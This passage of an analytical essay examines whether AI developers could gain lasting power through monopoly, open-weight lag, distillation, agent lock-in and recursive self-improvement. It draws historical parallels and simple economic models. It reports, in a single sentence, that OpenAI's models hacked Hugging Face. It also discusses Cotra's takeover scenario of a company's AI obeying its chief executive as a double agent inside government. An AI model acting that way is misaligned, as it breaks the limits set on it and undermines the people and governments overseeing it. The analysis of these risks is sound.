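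The threat worked quickly. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year. In return, Exame reports, Washington agreed to keep certain tariffs suspended, including an extra 100% tariff due to take effect in November 2025. The United States also suspended a rule, in force since late September, that extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. These concessions were substantial, but China had to suspend its own measures to get them, and each side could restore what it had suspended.

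On 9 November 2026 China extended the suspension by two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licences introduced in April 2025 remain in force. China has also suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), the analyst Bonnie Glaser says that general licensing requirements for these materials remain, as does a ban on exports to American military users. China can therefore supply carmakers while refusing arms makers, if it can tell where the material ends up.

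The truce is fragile. In late November Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity, and Beijing said it reserved the right to respond. Short extensions help a controller keep its leverage, because buyers get their supplies but cannot count on them for long.

They also give buyers a reason to look elsewhere, and VOA reports that American officials have urged other economic powers to do so. Japan's experience suggests that this takes a long time. After China interrupted shipments to it in 2010, Japan financed an Australian mining company, built up stocks and found ways to use less. Over roughly the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare earth supply fell from about 90% to about 60%. Japan became harder to coerce but still depended on China for most of its supply.

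### What recurs

| Case | What the controller gained | How long | Substitutes | State support or force | Could it single out a user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Union and the Associated Press | Influence over news and Congress | About 1866 to 1900 | Few | Public subsidies | Yes |
| Southern Pacific | Influence over one state's politics | About 1877 to 1910 | Few inland | Land grants and loans | Yes |
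| Railway time zones | A common standard | Since 1883 | Local time | Legal force from 1918 | No |
| East India Company | Government of territory | 1765 to 1858 | None for its subjects | Charter and army | Yes |
| German trade with Bulgaria | Political influence | 1930s | Few other buyers | A state and its army | Yes |
| Arab oil producers | Money and some diplomatic support | Five months of embargo, about a decade of high income | Few at first | States | Only poorly |
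| Governments using SWIFT | Information, and pressure on Iran and Russia | Since 2001 | Few | States | Yes |
| China's rare earths | Relief from tariffs and export rules | Since 2025 | Few | A state | Yes |

In every case except the time zones, people had few alternatives when the controller acted. In terms of the earlier formula, the controller held nearly all the supply available to them. The power lasted roughly until they had another option, whether that was a new oilfield, a new technology or a new governor.

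State support mattered at least as much. Lasar notes that by the 1870s the United States had given railway and telegraph enterprises almost 130 million acres, about 7% of the continental country. No company in the table coerced a foreign country without having its own army. The two that had only customers and lobbyists, Western Union and the Southern Pacific, won favourable laws and protected themselves from regulation but did not take over the government. The table has too few cases to prove that a company never could.

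Leverage was easier to use when a supplier could single out one user. Western Union could ruin Henry George without disturbing its other customers, and China can refuse to sell magnets to a missile factory while still selling them to everyone else. The Arab producers had to create a world shortage to put pressure on two countries, which gave every importer a reason to find other oil. Hosted AI allows very precise targeting, as Anthropic's access tiers show, so a supplier could put pressure on a few customers without alarming the rest.

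For people who fear control of AI, Western Union and SWIFT are the most worrying precedents, because both had few substitutes and could see what their users were doing. The East India Company is a more dramatic example, but its power depended on soldiers. Oil, rare earths and the alternatives to SWIFT support the counterargument that using leverage drives others to escape it. They also show that escape can take a decade or more and remain incomplete, which would be too slow if an AI developer could gain a decisive lead within three or four years.

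### Whether society reorganises around the controllers

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, compares AI to railways, telecommunications, oil, electricity and the internet. He writes that these technologies "reordered society around new infrastructure" and changed who could take part, benefit and accumulate power. History would only partly support the stronger claim that society reorganised itself around the infrastructure's controllers. Konwinski does not quite make that claim, though people could easily read him that way.

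California's politics revolved around the Southern Pacific railway for a generation. But time zones, which reorganised daily life around railway timetables, gave the railways little power over anyone, and factory owners themselves reorganised production around electricity. All these technologies changed who held power, but the new power often went to users or governments.

Konwinski's favourite counterexample is the internet. He argues that telephone and computer companies had strong incentives to close it, and that it stayed open because particular people, including Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee, designed it so that anyone could build on it. This is good evidence that concentration is not inevitable. But Farrell and Newman's work suggests that open protocols were not enough to prevent it, because much of the internet's traffic and data still came to pass through a few American companies.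 AI could follow the same course, with open models running on computers that a handful of companies own.

He also writes that Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently make some answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. This kind of interference can be harder to notice than Western Union cutting off Henry George, because a customer who gets slightly worse answers might blame its own engineers. But after the policy became public, researchers objected and the company quickly reversed it. Western Union's critics did not achieve a comparable change in thirty years of proposed laws.

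Konwinski wants governments, companies and donors to pay for a research commons with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories. A smaller rival might still be enough, if Clayton and colleagues are right that one with a tenth of the market can weaken a threat to cut customers off. Postal Telegraph had at least that share for much of its existence and gave some of Western Union's customers another way to send a message, but Western Union kept its dominance and its influence in Congress.

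## Whether a supplier of AI can keep its lead against rivals

Western Union's rivals had to string wires across the country before they could compete for its customers. An AI developer's rivals have to train a model, which is expensive, but they can then sell it to customers everywhere over the existing internet. If rivals can do this quickly, a supplier that overcharges its customers or refuses to serve them will soon lose them.

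### The case that AI is a natural monopoly

A market is a *natural monopoly* if one firm can supply it more cheaply than two. Let C(Q) be the cost to a single firm of producing a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms split Q into Q₁ and Q₂,

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

Suppose a town's water supply needs pipes that cost 80 and pumping that costs 20. One company can supply the town for 100. Two companies that each lay pipes along every street spend 180 in total. If they then compete on price, the price falls towards the cost of pumping, and neither recovers what it spent on pipes.

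The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may work in a similar way, and the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have raised similar concerns. Goldstein and Salib (2026) set out the case in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* before arguing against it. Training a model is expensive but answering a question is cheap, so the average cost of an answer falls as the developer gains customers. Customers also supply data that the developer can use to improve the model, which attracts more customers. Only a handful of companies already make the most capable models.

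In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) also expects the market to become less competitive. He emphasises that the large technology companies control computing power, data, models and distribution channels, and can use any of these against newcomers.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and answering ChatGPT's users cost around $5 billion, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

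These figures still meet the exact definition of a natural monopoly. If the cost per answer is constant, one firm can serve the market for $6 billion, while two firms need $7 billion because each has to train a model. But the second firm adds only 17% to the total cost, compared with 80% in the water example, and revenue would cover both firms' costs unless competition cut prices nearly in half. Goldstein and Salib have therefore shown that several suppliers might survive, which matters more to customers than whether the definition applies.

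Their figures probably understate the fixed cost, though, because a developer also pays for researchers and failed experiments. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose a lot of money and attribute the losses mainly to spending on research and growth. If training and research together cost each developer $10 billion, a second firm would raise the total from $15 billion to $25 billion, and the same revenue would not cover even one firm's costs.

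The assumption that each extra answer stays cheap may also be wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. A developer that has run out of chips must bid for more, so a rival with spare chips could serve the next customer more cheaply. A chip shortage therefore makes a monopoly in models less likely, but it strengthens the position of chip owners.

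Goldstein and Salib add that models differ enough for some customers to pay for two or three, and that newcomers have overtaken a dominant firm before. In 2017 Google had just invented the design behind today's language models and had far more money and computing power than any start-up, but OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. They were partly funded by other large technology companies, so their success is weaker evidence that a newcomer could do the same without such a backer.

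### Learning from users

The argument about user data rests on a comparison with social media, where each new member makes the network more useful to the others. Goldstein and Salib think the argument is out of date, because developers now improve their models mainly through *reinforcement learning*. Engineers build a virtual environment full of hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. A developer can build such environments without any customers.

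Learning too much from users can even make a model worse. Goldstein and Salib cite OpenAI's trouble in 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that flattered people.

Goldstein and Salib go too far in calling user data irrelevant "to a first approximation". Reinforcement learning works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming. In sales or law, the best evidence of whether an AI system succeeded may be a record of what happened to real customers, and a supplier with many customers could collect more of those records. SpaceX's decision to train a model jointly with Cursor suggests that records of programmers' work have some value too. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could become important again, for example if a model learned an electrician's trade by watching over video and directing a person's hands, although they point out that the developer might have to pay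 that person.

Environments also cost money to build. If they replace user data, a small developer no longer needs millions of users, but it still needs enough capital to pay for engineers and computing.

### How far behind the followers are

Goldstein and Salib's strongest argument is that rivals can catch up quickly and for much less money. They write that OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, the best language model of 2023, and that in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a clearly better one, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI also had research costs, and that because DeepSeek published its method, others can repeat it for about the same sum.

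Several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how long ago closed models reached the level open ones are at now. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyberattacks, using separate tasks and simulated networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models released months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several more recent estimates.

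| What was measured | Published | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's general index | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

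The lag has therefore been short, but it isn't clear that it is shrinking. AISI's figure fell, while Epoch's general figure rose slightly.

Measuring the lag in months can also make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching GPT-5.4, which was only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60. Epoch AI reports that the average gap on its own index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from one to the other.

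The tests may miss some of what matters to buyers. Interconnects points out that Epoch's index and a similar one from the American government test programming with a simple standard set-up, but developers train their models to work with much more elaborate coding tools. Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests.

Some evidence suggests that open models have become useful for paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for anything economically valuable. By August 2026, they thought GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and other tasks that had raised Anthropic's revenue to more than $65 billion a year. This doesn't show that Anthropic's customers had switched to open models.

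Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. Prices can fall quickly even at the frontier. Goldstein and Salib note that OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of input for its o3 model and $1.25 for GPT-5, which was better. That fall took less than four months, from o3's release in April 2025 to GPT-5's in August, not the eight months they give. Input is only part of a customer's bill, because suppliers charge separately for output.

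### Why followers catch up

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) explain how followers can gain a capability without overtaking the leader. The cost of training a model to a given level falls because chips do more computing per dollar and better algorithms need less computing. For example, the cost of training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

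These savings have two effects. More people can afford to train a model with a given capability (the *access effect*), and everyone, including the leader, can train a better model for the same money (the *performance effect*). Followers therefore keep gaining capabilities that only the leader used to have, while the leader moves on to new ones.

A rough calculation shows how long a follower would take. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the cost of training every eight months, and Pilz and colleagues cite one that the computing a dollar buys doubles every two years. Over two years, algorithms would halve the cost three times and chips once. Four halvings in 24 months is one every six months. If a leader spends *R* times as much on training as a follower, and neither changes its budget, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

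6 × log₂ *R* months.

A follower with half the leader's budget is six months behind, and one with a tenth is about 20 months behind. By the time the second follower matches the leader's current model, the leader has advanced by another 20 months.

The calculation fits DeepSeek's V3 quite well. V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4, by which time the cost of matching GPT-4 should have fallen from $100 million to about $9 million. DeepSeek's figure of just over $5 million is fairly close, given that it leaves out some costs.

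Falling costs do not explain a four-month lag, because the cost of matching a model falls by only 37% in that time. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index against GPT-5's 150, well within the margin of error. If better algorithms were K2.5's only advantage, it would have needed about 60% as much computing as GPT-5. Epoch's estimates imply that it used less than 10%, although Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative.

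Followers probably save a great deal by learning from the leaders. They can see which approaches work, hire people who have used them, and use *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. In a July 2026 post on Anthropic's website, Amodei wrote that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

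Amodei has a commercial interest in saying this, but K2.5 is consistent with it. If he is right, followers stay close partly because leaders sell access to their best models. A leader that kept its best model in-house would give rivals much less to copy, and their lag might grow towards the 20 months in the calculation. The leader would also give up the revenue from selling access to that model.

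### Kimi K3 and the open-weights letter

Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, K3 shocked Silicon Valley by nearly matching the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open models, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research through distillation.

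Microsoft then organised a letter, dated 24 July, defending open-weight models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia and Amazon. The letter argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", weakens competition and leaves critical technology to a few providers. It also described distillation as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft.

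Many of the signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, stayed out at first but signed later. Two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as an opponent of open models.

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and critics including David Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with the letter that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but disputed its claims about safety. So both sides accepted that open models limit what closed suppliers can charge.

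### Whether scaling concentrates power

In his August post, Amodei said that AI tends to concentrate power because of *scaling laws*, the regular way models improve as developers use more computing power on them. He said open weights help a little but mostly shift the concentration to whoever has the most computing power, meaning roughly the frontier developers and perhaps hardware suppliers.

Goldstein and Salib use the same scaling laws to argue the opposite. Each further improvement takes far more computing than the last, so a developer with a much smaller budget can build a model that is nearly as good. Suppose ten times as much computing cuts a model's errors by 11%. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing then makes about 12% more errors, and the leader would need roughly a million times its present computing to halve its own errors.

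Whether scaling concentrates power therefore depends on how much a small advantage matters. Pilz and colleagues describe two situations in which it matters a lot. The first is a *threshold*, where a slightly better model can do something that no earlier model could. Long tasks may often work this way. A model that makes a fatal mistake in 2% of steps finishes a 100-step task only 13% of the time, while one that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps finishes 37% of the time. Until others reach the threshold, the leader may have the market to itself. The second is a contest such as a lawsuit or high-speed trading.

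A small advantage is worth little once a task reaches a *performance ceiling*, where a better model no longer helps. Computers could recognise handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so nobody pays much extra for a more accurate digit reader. The performance effect disappears at a ceiling while the access effect continues, so followers catch up.

Amodei's claim therefore seems right for computer security and the longest programming projects, but wrong for work that many models already do well enough. Such work might make up most of the economy at any given time, although each new model could make possible new kinds of work that only its developer can sell.

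His claim about open weights is partly right too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, according to Tunguz. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of eight of Nvidia's larger data-centre chips. A medium-sized company could buy or rent a server with eight such chips, but serving millions of people would take a great many of these servers. A handful of large companies own most of the world's AI compute.

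Still, when several cloud companies offer the same open model, a customer in a dispute with one can get the same model from another, so no single company has much leverage unless they all refuse together or chips are so scarce that the others have none to spare. Customers with modest needs may not depend on cloud companies at all. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer chips matched the frontier within a year.

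Owning compute and leading in AI are also less closely connected than Amodei implies. Anthropic reportedly rents data centre space from SpaceX, a competitor. Some of the power that he thinks would shift away from frontier developers already belongs to the companies that rent data centre space to them.

### What a short lead is worth

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a new model and earns an extra $1 billion a month, after running costs, until a rival has an equally good one. With a four-month lead, the developer earns an extra $4 billion, so it loses $1 billion on the model. With an eight-month lead, it makes a $3 billion profit. It breaks even at five months, which is within the range of lags that Epoch and AISI have measured.

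This favors the developer because it assumes that the extra income stays at its full level until a rival catches up, whereas rivals usually close the gap gradually. In the last column of the table, the extra income instead starts at $1 billion a month and falls steadily to zero by the end of the lead.

| Length of lead | Profit if the extra income lasts until the end | Profit if it falls steadily |
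|---|---|---|
| 4 months | −$1 billion | −$3 billion |
| 5 months | $0 | −$2.5 billion |
| 8 months | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 12 months | $7 billion | $1 billion |

A developer could therefore stay ahead of all its rivals for years while losing money. If it released a $5 billion model every four months, each time just as its rivals caught up, it would lose $1 billion per model even in the more favourable case. It could continue only as long as investors, a government or another part of the company covered the losses. Google's advertising business could do so for a long time, but an independent developer might not be able to.

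Falling behind could be worse, however, if customers who want the best model move all their business to a rival. The example also leaves out any use of the model to build its successor, which could make a short lead far more valuable.

Goldstein and Salib think that brief leads may be good for the public, because a developer earns high profits for a few months, which rewards it for investing, before fast followers bring the price down. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose work implies that innovation is greatest when firms face some competition, but not so much that they cannot profit from an invention. Corrigan describes the same relationship as an inverted U.

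This is an argument against breaking up the leaders too soon, but it doesn't show that their leads will stay brief. Corrigan's main example shows what can happen when a lead lasts. The American telephone company AT&T used its monopoly profits to support Bell Labs, whose inventions led to the semiconductor and the solar cell. But AT&T held back inventions that might have hurt its existing business, including the answering machine and the speakerphone. Many of the laboratory's discoveries became useful products only after an antitrust settlement in 1956 forced the company to license more than 7,800 patents.

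Competition could also limit AI companies' profits while leaving the companies large. In one scenario that Goldstein and Salib present as possible, though not necessarily likely, world output reaches $672 trillion by 2045, and four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, about 1.5% of that output. Competition holds their profit margins to about 1%, so each earns $100 billion, roughly what Google earns now. Goldstein and Salib still describe the companies as immensely powerful.

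### Agents that know their users

A supplier that loses its technical lead can still keep its customers if leaving is difficult. The evidence on how readily AI customers switch is thin and mixed. Fradkin found apps using several models, while Demirer and colleagues found most firms concentrating on one.

Switching suppliers may become harder as people use AI *agents*, which carry out tasks for them, such as sending emails, making reservations and buying things. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun notes that Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all launched personal agents within a few months, joining Google and Microsoft. He argues that an agent that has learned someone's preferences and has access to their bank, calendar and email is much harder to replace than a chatbot. He also says that Google, Meta and Microsoft are promoting their agents through existing products, for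 example by bundling them with Android, WhatsApp and Office, and are restricting rivals' access to those products.

Suppose a rival's agent would be worth $10 a month more to someone, but teaching it their habits and reconnecting their accounts would take time and trouble they value at $60. Switching is worthwhile only if they expect the rival to stay better for more than six months. If developers overtake one another every few months, the person might reasonably never switch. A company that happened to lead when most people chose their first agent could then keep those customers long after its rivals had caught up.

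Von Thun gives no data on how many people stay with an agent they would otherwise leave, and he directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Switching could also become easier. A user might ask the old agent to write down everything it knows about them and give the result to the new one. That would be harder if the old supplier blocked it, or if the agent's knowledge were spread across several services owned by the same company. Von Thun says the market for agents is still competitive, so for now the difficulty of switching could plausibly make a short lead last, but there isn't much evidence that it has.

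### Four possible markets

In *Who Wins AI?* (December 2026), the policy researcher Maximilian Gahntz describes four futures for the AI market, which differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Little capital needed | A great deal of capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | *Generic AI*: many companies catch up, and most of the value goes to applications and distribution | *Brent Crude AI*: a few very large producers sell nearly the same thing, and most of the value goes to infrastructure |
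| **Models stay distinct** | *Specialized Frontiers*: general models are alike, but companies with private data keep a lead in particular fields | *Big AI*: bigger models keep getting better, and a few companies earn high profits |

Goldstein and Salib's prediction is closest to Generic AI, and Amodei's account of scaling is closest to Big AI. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the very high prices investors have paid for shares in frontier developers.

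The evidence from 2026 doesn't fit any one of the four well. Open models lag by only a few months, which makes AI look interchangeable for ordinary work, but buyers still seem willing to pay extra for the best coding agents. How much capital a rival needs depends partly on distillation. If followers can copy most of what a leader learns, building a competitive model may be fairly cheap even when building the first one costs billions. If leaders find a way to prevent copying, or stop selling their best models, the market would move towards the right-hand column.

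Gahntz expects the companies that supply chips and computing power to do well in all four futures. Even under Generic AI, where a European business could choose among many good models, it might still have to run them on American cloud companies' computers.

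## Whether AI that improves AI could make a short lead permanent

A lead of a few months is worth little if rivals then catch up, but it could be worth far more if the developer uses its model to build a better one in that time. Unlike a power station, an AI system that writes code and runs experiments can at least help design its successor.

Engineers have long used similar feedback, making better machine tools with existing ones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that on a loose definition almost any technology contributes to its own improvement. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if a developer's staff and computing power stayed the same, an effect they call *self-sustaining acceleration*.

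Turning access to one good model into lasting superiority takes several steps, and any of them could fail.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| A developer has a better model than its rivals | Secure weights, and a way to keep rivals from using the model in their own research |
| The model speeds up the developer's research | AI that helps with the slowest parts of research, and enough chips for experiments |
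| The gap widens | Gains that grow with each generation, and rivals who cannot copy them quickly |
| The gap becomes economic or military superiority | Factories, materials and time, before rivals or governments intervene |

Selling access to its best model weakens a developer's lead, because rivals can then use the model for their own AI research unless the developer can stop them. The policy that Anthropic reversed after researchers objected might have prevented such use.

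### Whether a company could overpower a state

In her 5 June post *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use it to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. She suggests that auditors may later need it to spot fraud, and police to stop killer drones.

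She then supposes that one company is a few months ahead when AI becomes as good as people at AI research. That gap matters little now, because the leading models are fairly interchangeable. If progress became enormously faster, the same few months could put the leader's AI far beyond anyone else's. No other system could then reliably defend against it, and people might have to "rely entirely on *Claude*" for protection from Claude.

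Cotra describes two ways this could give a company power over a state. The company could sell its AI to the army and the police, who would come to depend on it. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

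Her point about defence is persuasive for contests in which both sides keep adapting, but a defender does not always have to match the attacker. Once someone fixes a software flaw, it stays fixed, and the operators of a power grid can disconnect its controls from the internet. A company seeking an advantage through weapons would also have to build factories while being watched by a government with strong reasons to stop it. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely, but that it would bring its own dangers because the executive branch could then decide what the AI was trained to do.

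Cotra doubts that anyone could keep several companies level, and she thinks a tighter race would leave less time for safety work. She would rather require companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with outsiders checking both. The sales rule would probably help keep leads short, but it would spread dangerous abilities just as fast.

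### Months and capability

Cotra's argument depends on the difference between a lead measured in months and a lead measured in capability. A simple model shows how they can come apart. Suppose that each developer's capability *A* grows at the rate

*k* × *A*^φ,

where *k* sets the general pace of research and φ (phi) is how strongly capability speeds up further progress. The leader starts at 2 and the follower at 1. In the table, *A*₀ is a developer's starting capability and *t* is time.

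| φ | Capability at time *t* | Moment chosen | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *A*₀ + *kt* | *kt* = 4 | 6 | 5 | 1.2 | *kt* = 1 |
| 1 | *A*₀ × e^(*kt*) | *kt* = 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2 | *kt* = 0.69 |
| 2 | *A*₀ / (1 − *A*₀*kt*) | *kt* = 0.4 | 10 | 1.7 | 6 | *kt* = 0.5 |

If φ is 0, capability does not help research, so both developers gain the same amount in the same time and the leader's head start matters less and less. If φ is 1, both grow by the same percentage and the ratio stays at 2. If φ is 2, twice the capability means four times the rate of progress, so the leader pulls away. The formula then gives the leader infinite capability at *kt* = 0.5, which Cunningham and colleagues would call an *intelligence explosion*. In reality, something would have to slow the leader before then.

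The last column shows how long the follower needs to reach the leader's starting point. The lag never changes, because the follower moves along the same path as the leader, only later. Suppose φ is 2 and the lag is four months. After 3.2 months, the leader has gone from 2 to 10, while the follower has reached only 1.7. Four months after that, the follower also reaches 10. So recursive improvement does not by itself make a lead last longer, but it does make the gap between leader and follower larger for the same lag.

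If the leader reaches a ceiling at 10, the follower catches up four months later. To make its lead permanent, the leader has to use it before then to obtain something the follower cannot match, such as most of the world's chips or military control.

Copying shrinks the gap but may not stop it from widening. Suppose the follower in the same example can copy whatever the leader had 0.8 months earlier. When the leader reaches 10, the follower has 5, so the ratio is 2 instead of the 6 it would be without copying. Less than two weeks later, the leader has 20 and the follower has 6.7, so the ratio is 3. To stop the ratio from growing, the follower would have to keep shortening the delay.

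A company that was first to automate its research could still lose to a rival with much more computing power. If the pace of research *k* is proportional to a developer's chips, a follower with twice as many chips as the leader keeps the ratio between them at exactly 2, even when φ is 2. With three times as many, it catches up after two months and then overtakes the leader.

### How strong the feedback is

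In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, φ has two parts. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. This effect is usually weak because researchers find the easy ideas first, and it has been well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. The second part comes from AI itself, because better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help people find better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the two parts add up to more than 1.

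They rearrange this condition so that they can compare it with data. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Capability rises by about 6.5 points on Epoch's index when algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient. The remaining number, the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point of capability, must therefore be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

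Nobody has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point of AI capability. One rough estimate uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The best public Claude model at the time of the survey was 16 points above the one Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies did not clearly show any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points to meet that threshold.

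Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true value below 9%. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest improvements in AI probably helped researchers more than the early ones did. They conclude the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but may be getting stronger. They also say their data are poor and the model could be wrong.

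The need to run experiments is one reason faster thinking might not bring much faster progress. By one estimate, 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If chips are scarce, thousands of AI agents with good ideas may spend much of their time waiting to test them. Some algorithmic improvements also help only in larger training runs, so a developer that stopped adding chips might soon stop benefiting from these improvements.

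AI may also improve some parts of the work much more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half the computing. If AI cuts the computing for one of them to almost nothing, training still needs about half as much computing as before, so efficiency only doubles. Progress would then stall until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect such *growth spurts*, which could look like the start of an intelligence explosion while they lasted.

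They also think that AI will probably accelerate first in work where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. A developer might then get far ahead in those fields without being able to run a factory any better than its rivals. But it is also easy to check whether an attempt to break into a computer has succeeded, so even a narrow acceleration could be dangerous in computer security, where Cotra's argument begins.

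### What the developers' own evidence shows

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public tests can show what AI can do but not how much it speeds up AI development. That evidence has to come from inside the companies, which gain from seeming to be ahead. Anthropic has also called for slower development, so signs of rapid acceleration support its case for slowing down as well as its appeal to investors.

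In September, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In *AI is now building AI*, Raj explains that Claude leads a task if it can do most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude at least did large parts under close direction. It did not work fully on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

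Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July records and had Claude study how staff and AI did them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A separate Claude model then rated how automated each kind of task was. This is weak evidence for the exact figure, since the company used its own product to grade itself. The rise since February is more informative, if Anthropic rated both months the same way.

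The figure is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the slowest step at Anthropic is now people checking the code that Claude writes.

In *Research acceleration*, a post from early September, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI also said it had paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a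 company that hosts AI models. A leader that has to pause to make its systems safe loses part of its lead.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and also employs Cunningham. In May METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey was not very informative, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In August Anthropic said in another risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not believe AI had doubled the pace (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)).

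METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it. This is stronger evidence than outsiders had in the spring, when Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had probably not helped researchers enough to cause a large acceleration.

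METR's estimate need not contradict what Anthropic said in August. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its past pace, while Anthropic compared it with the pace it would have had without AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then have multiplied that pace by about 1.6, which is less than two.

Some of Anthropic's employees said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. That could be true of particular tasks but not of research as a whole. If half the work went 12 times as fast and the rest did not speed up, the work as a whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

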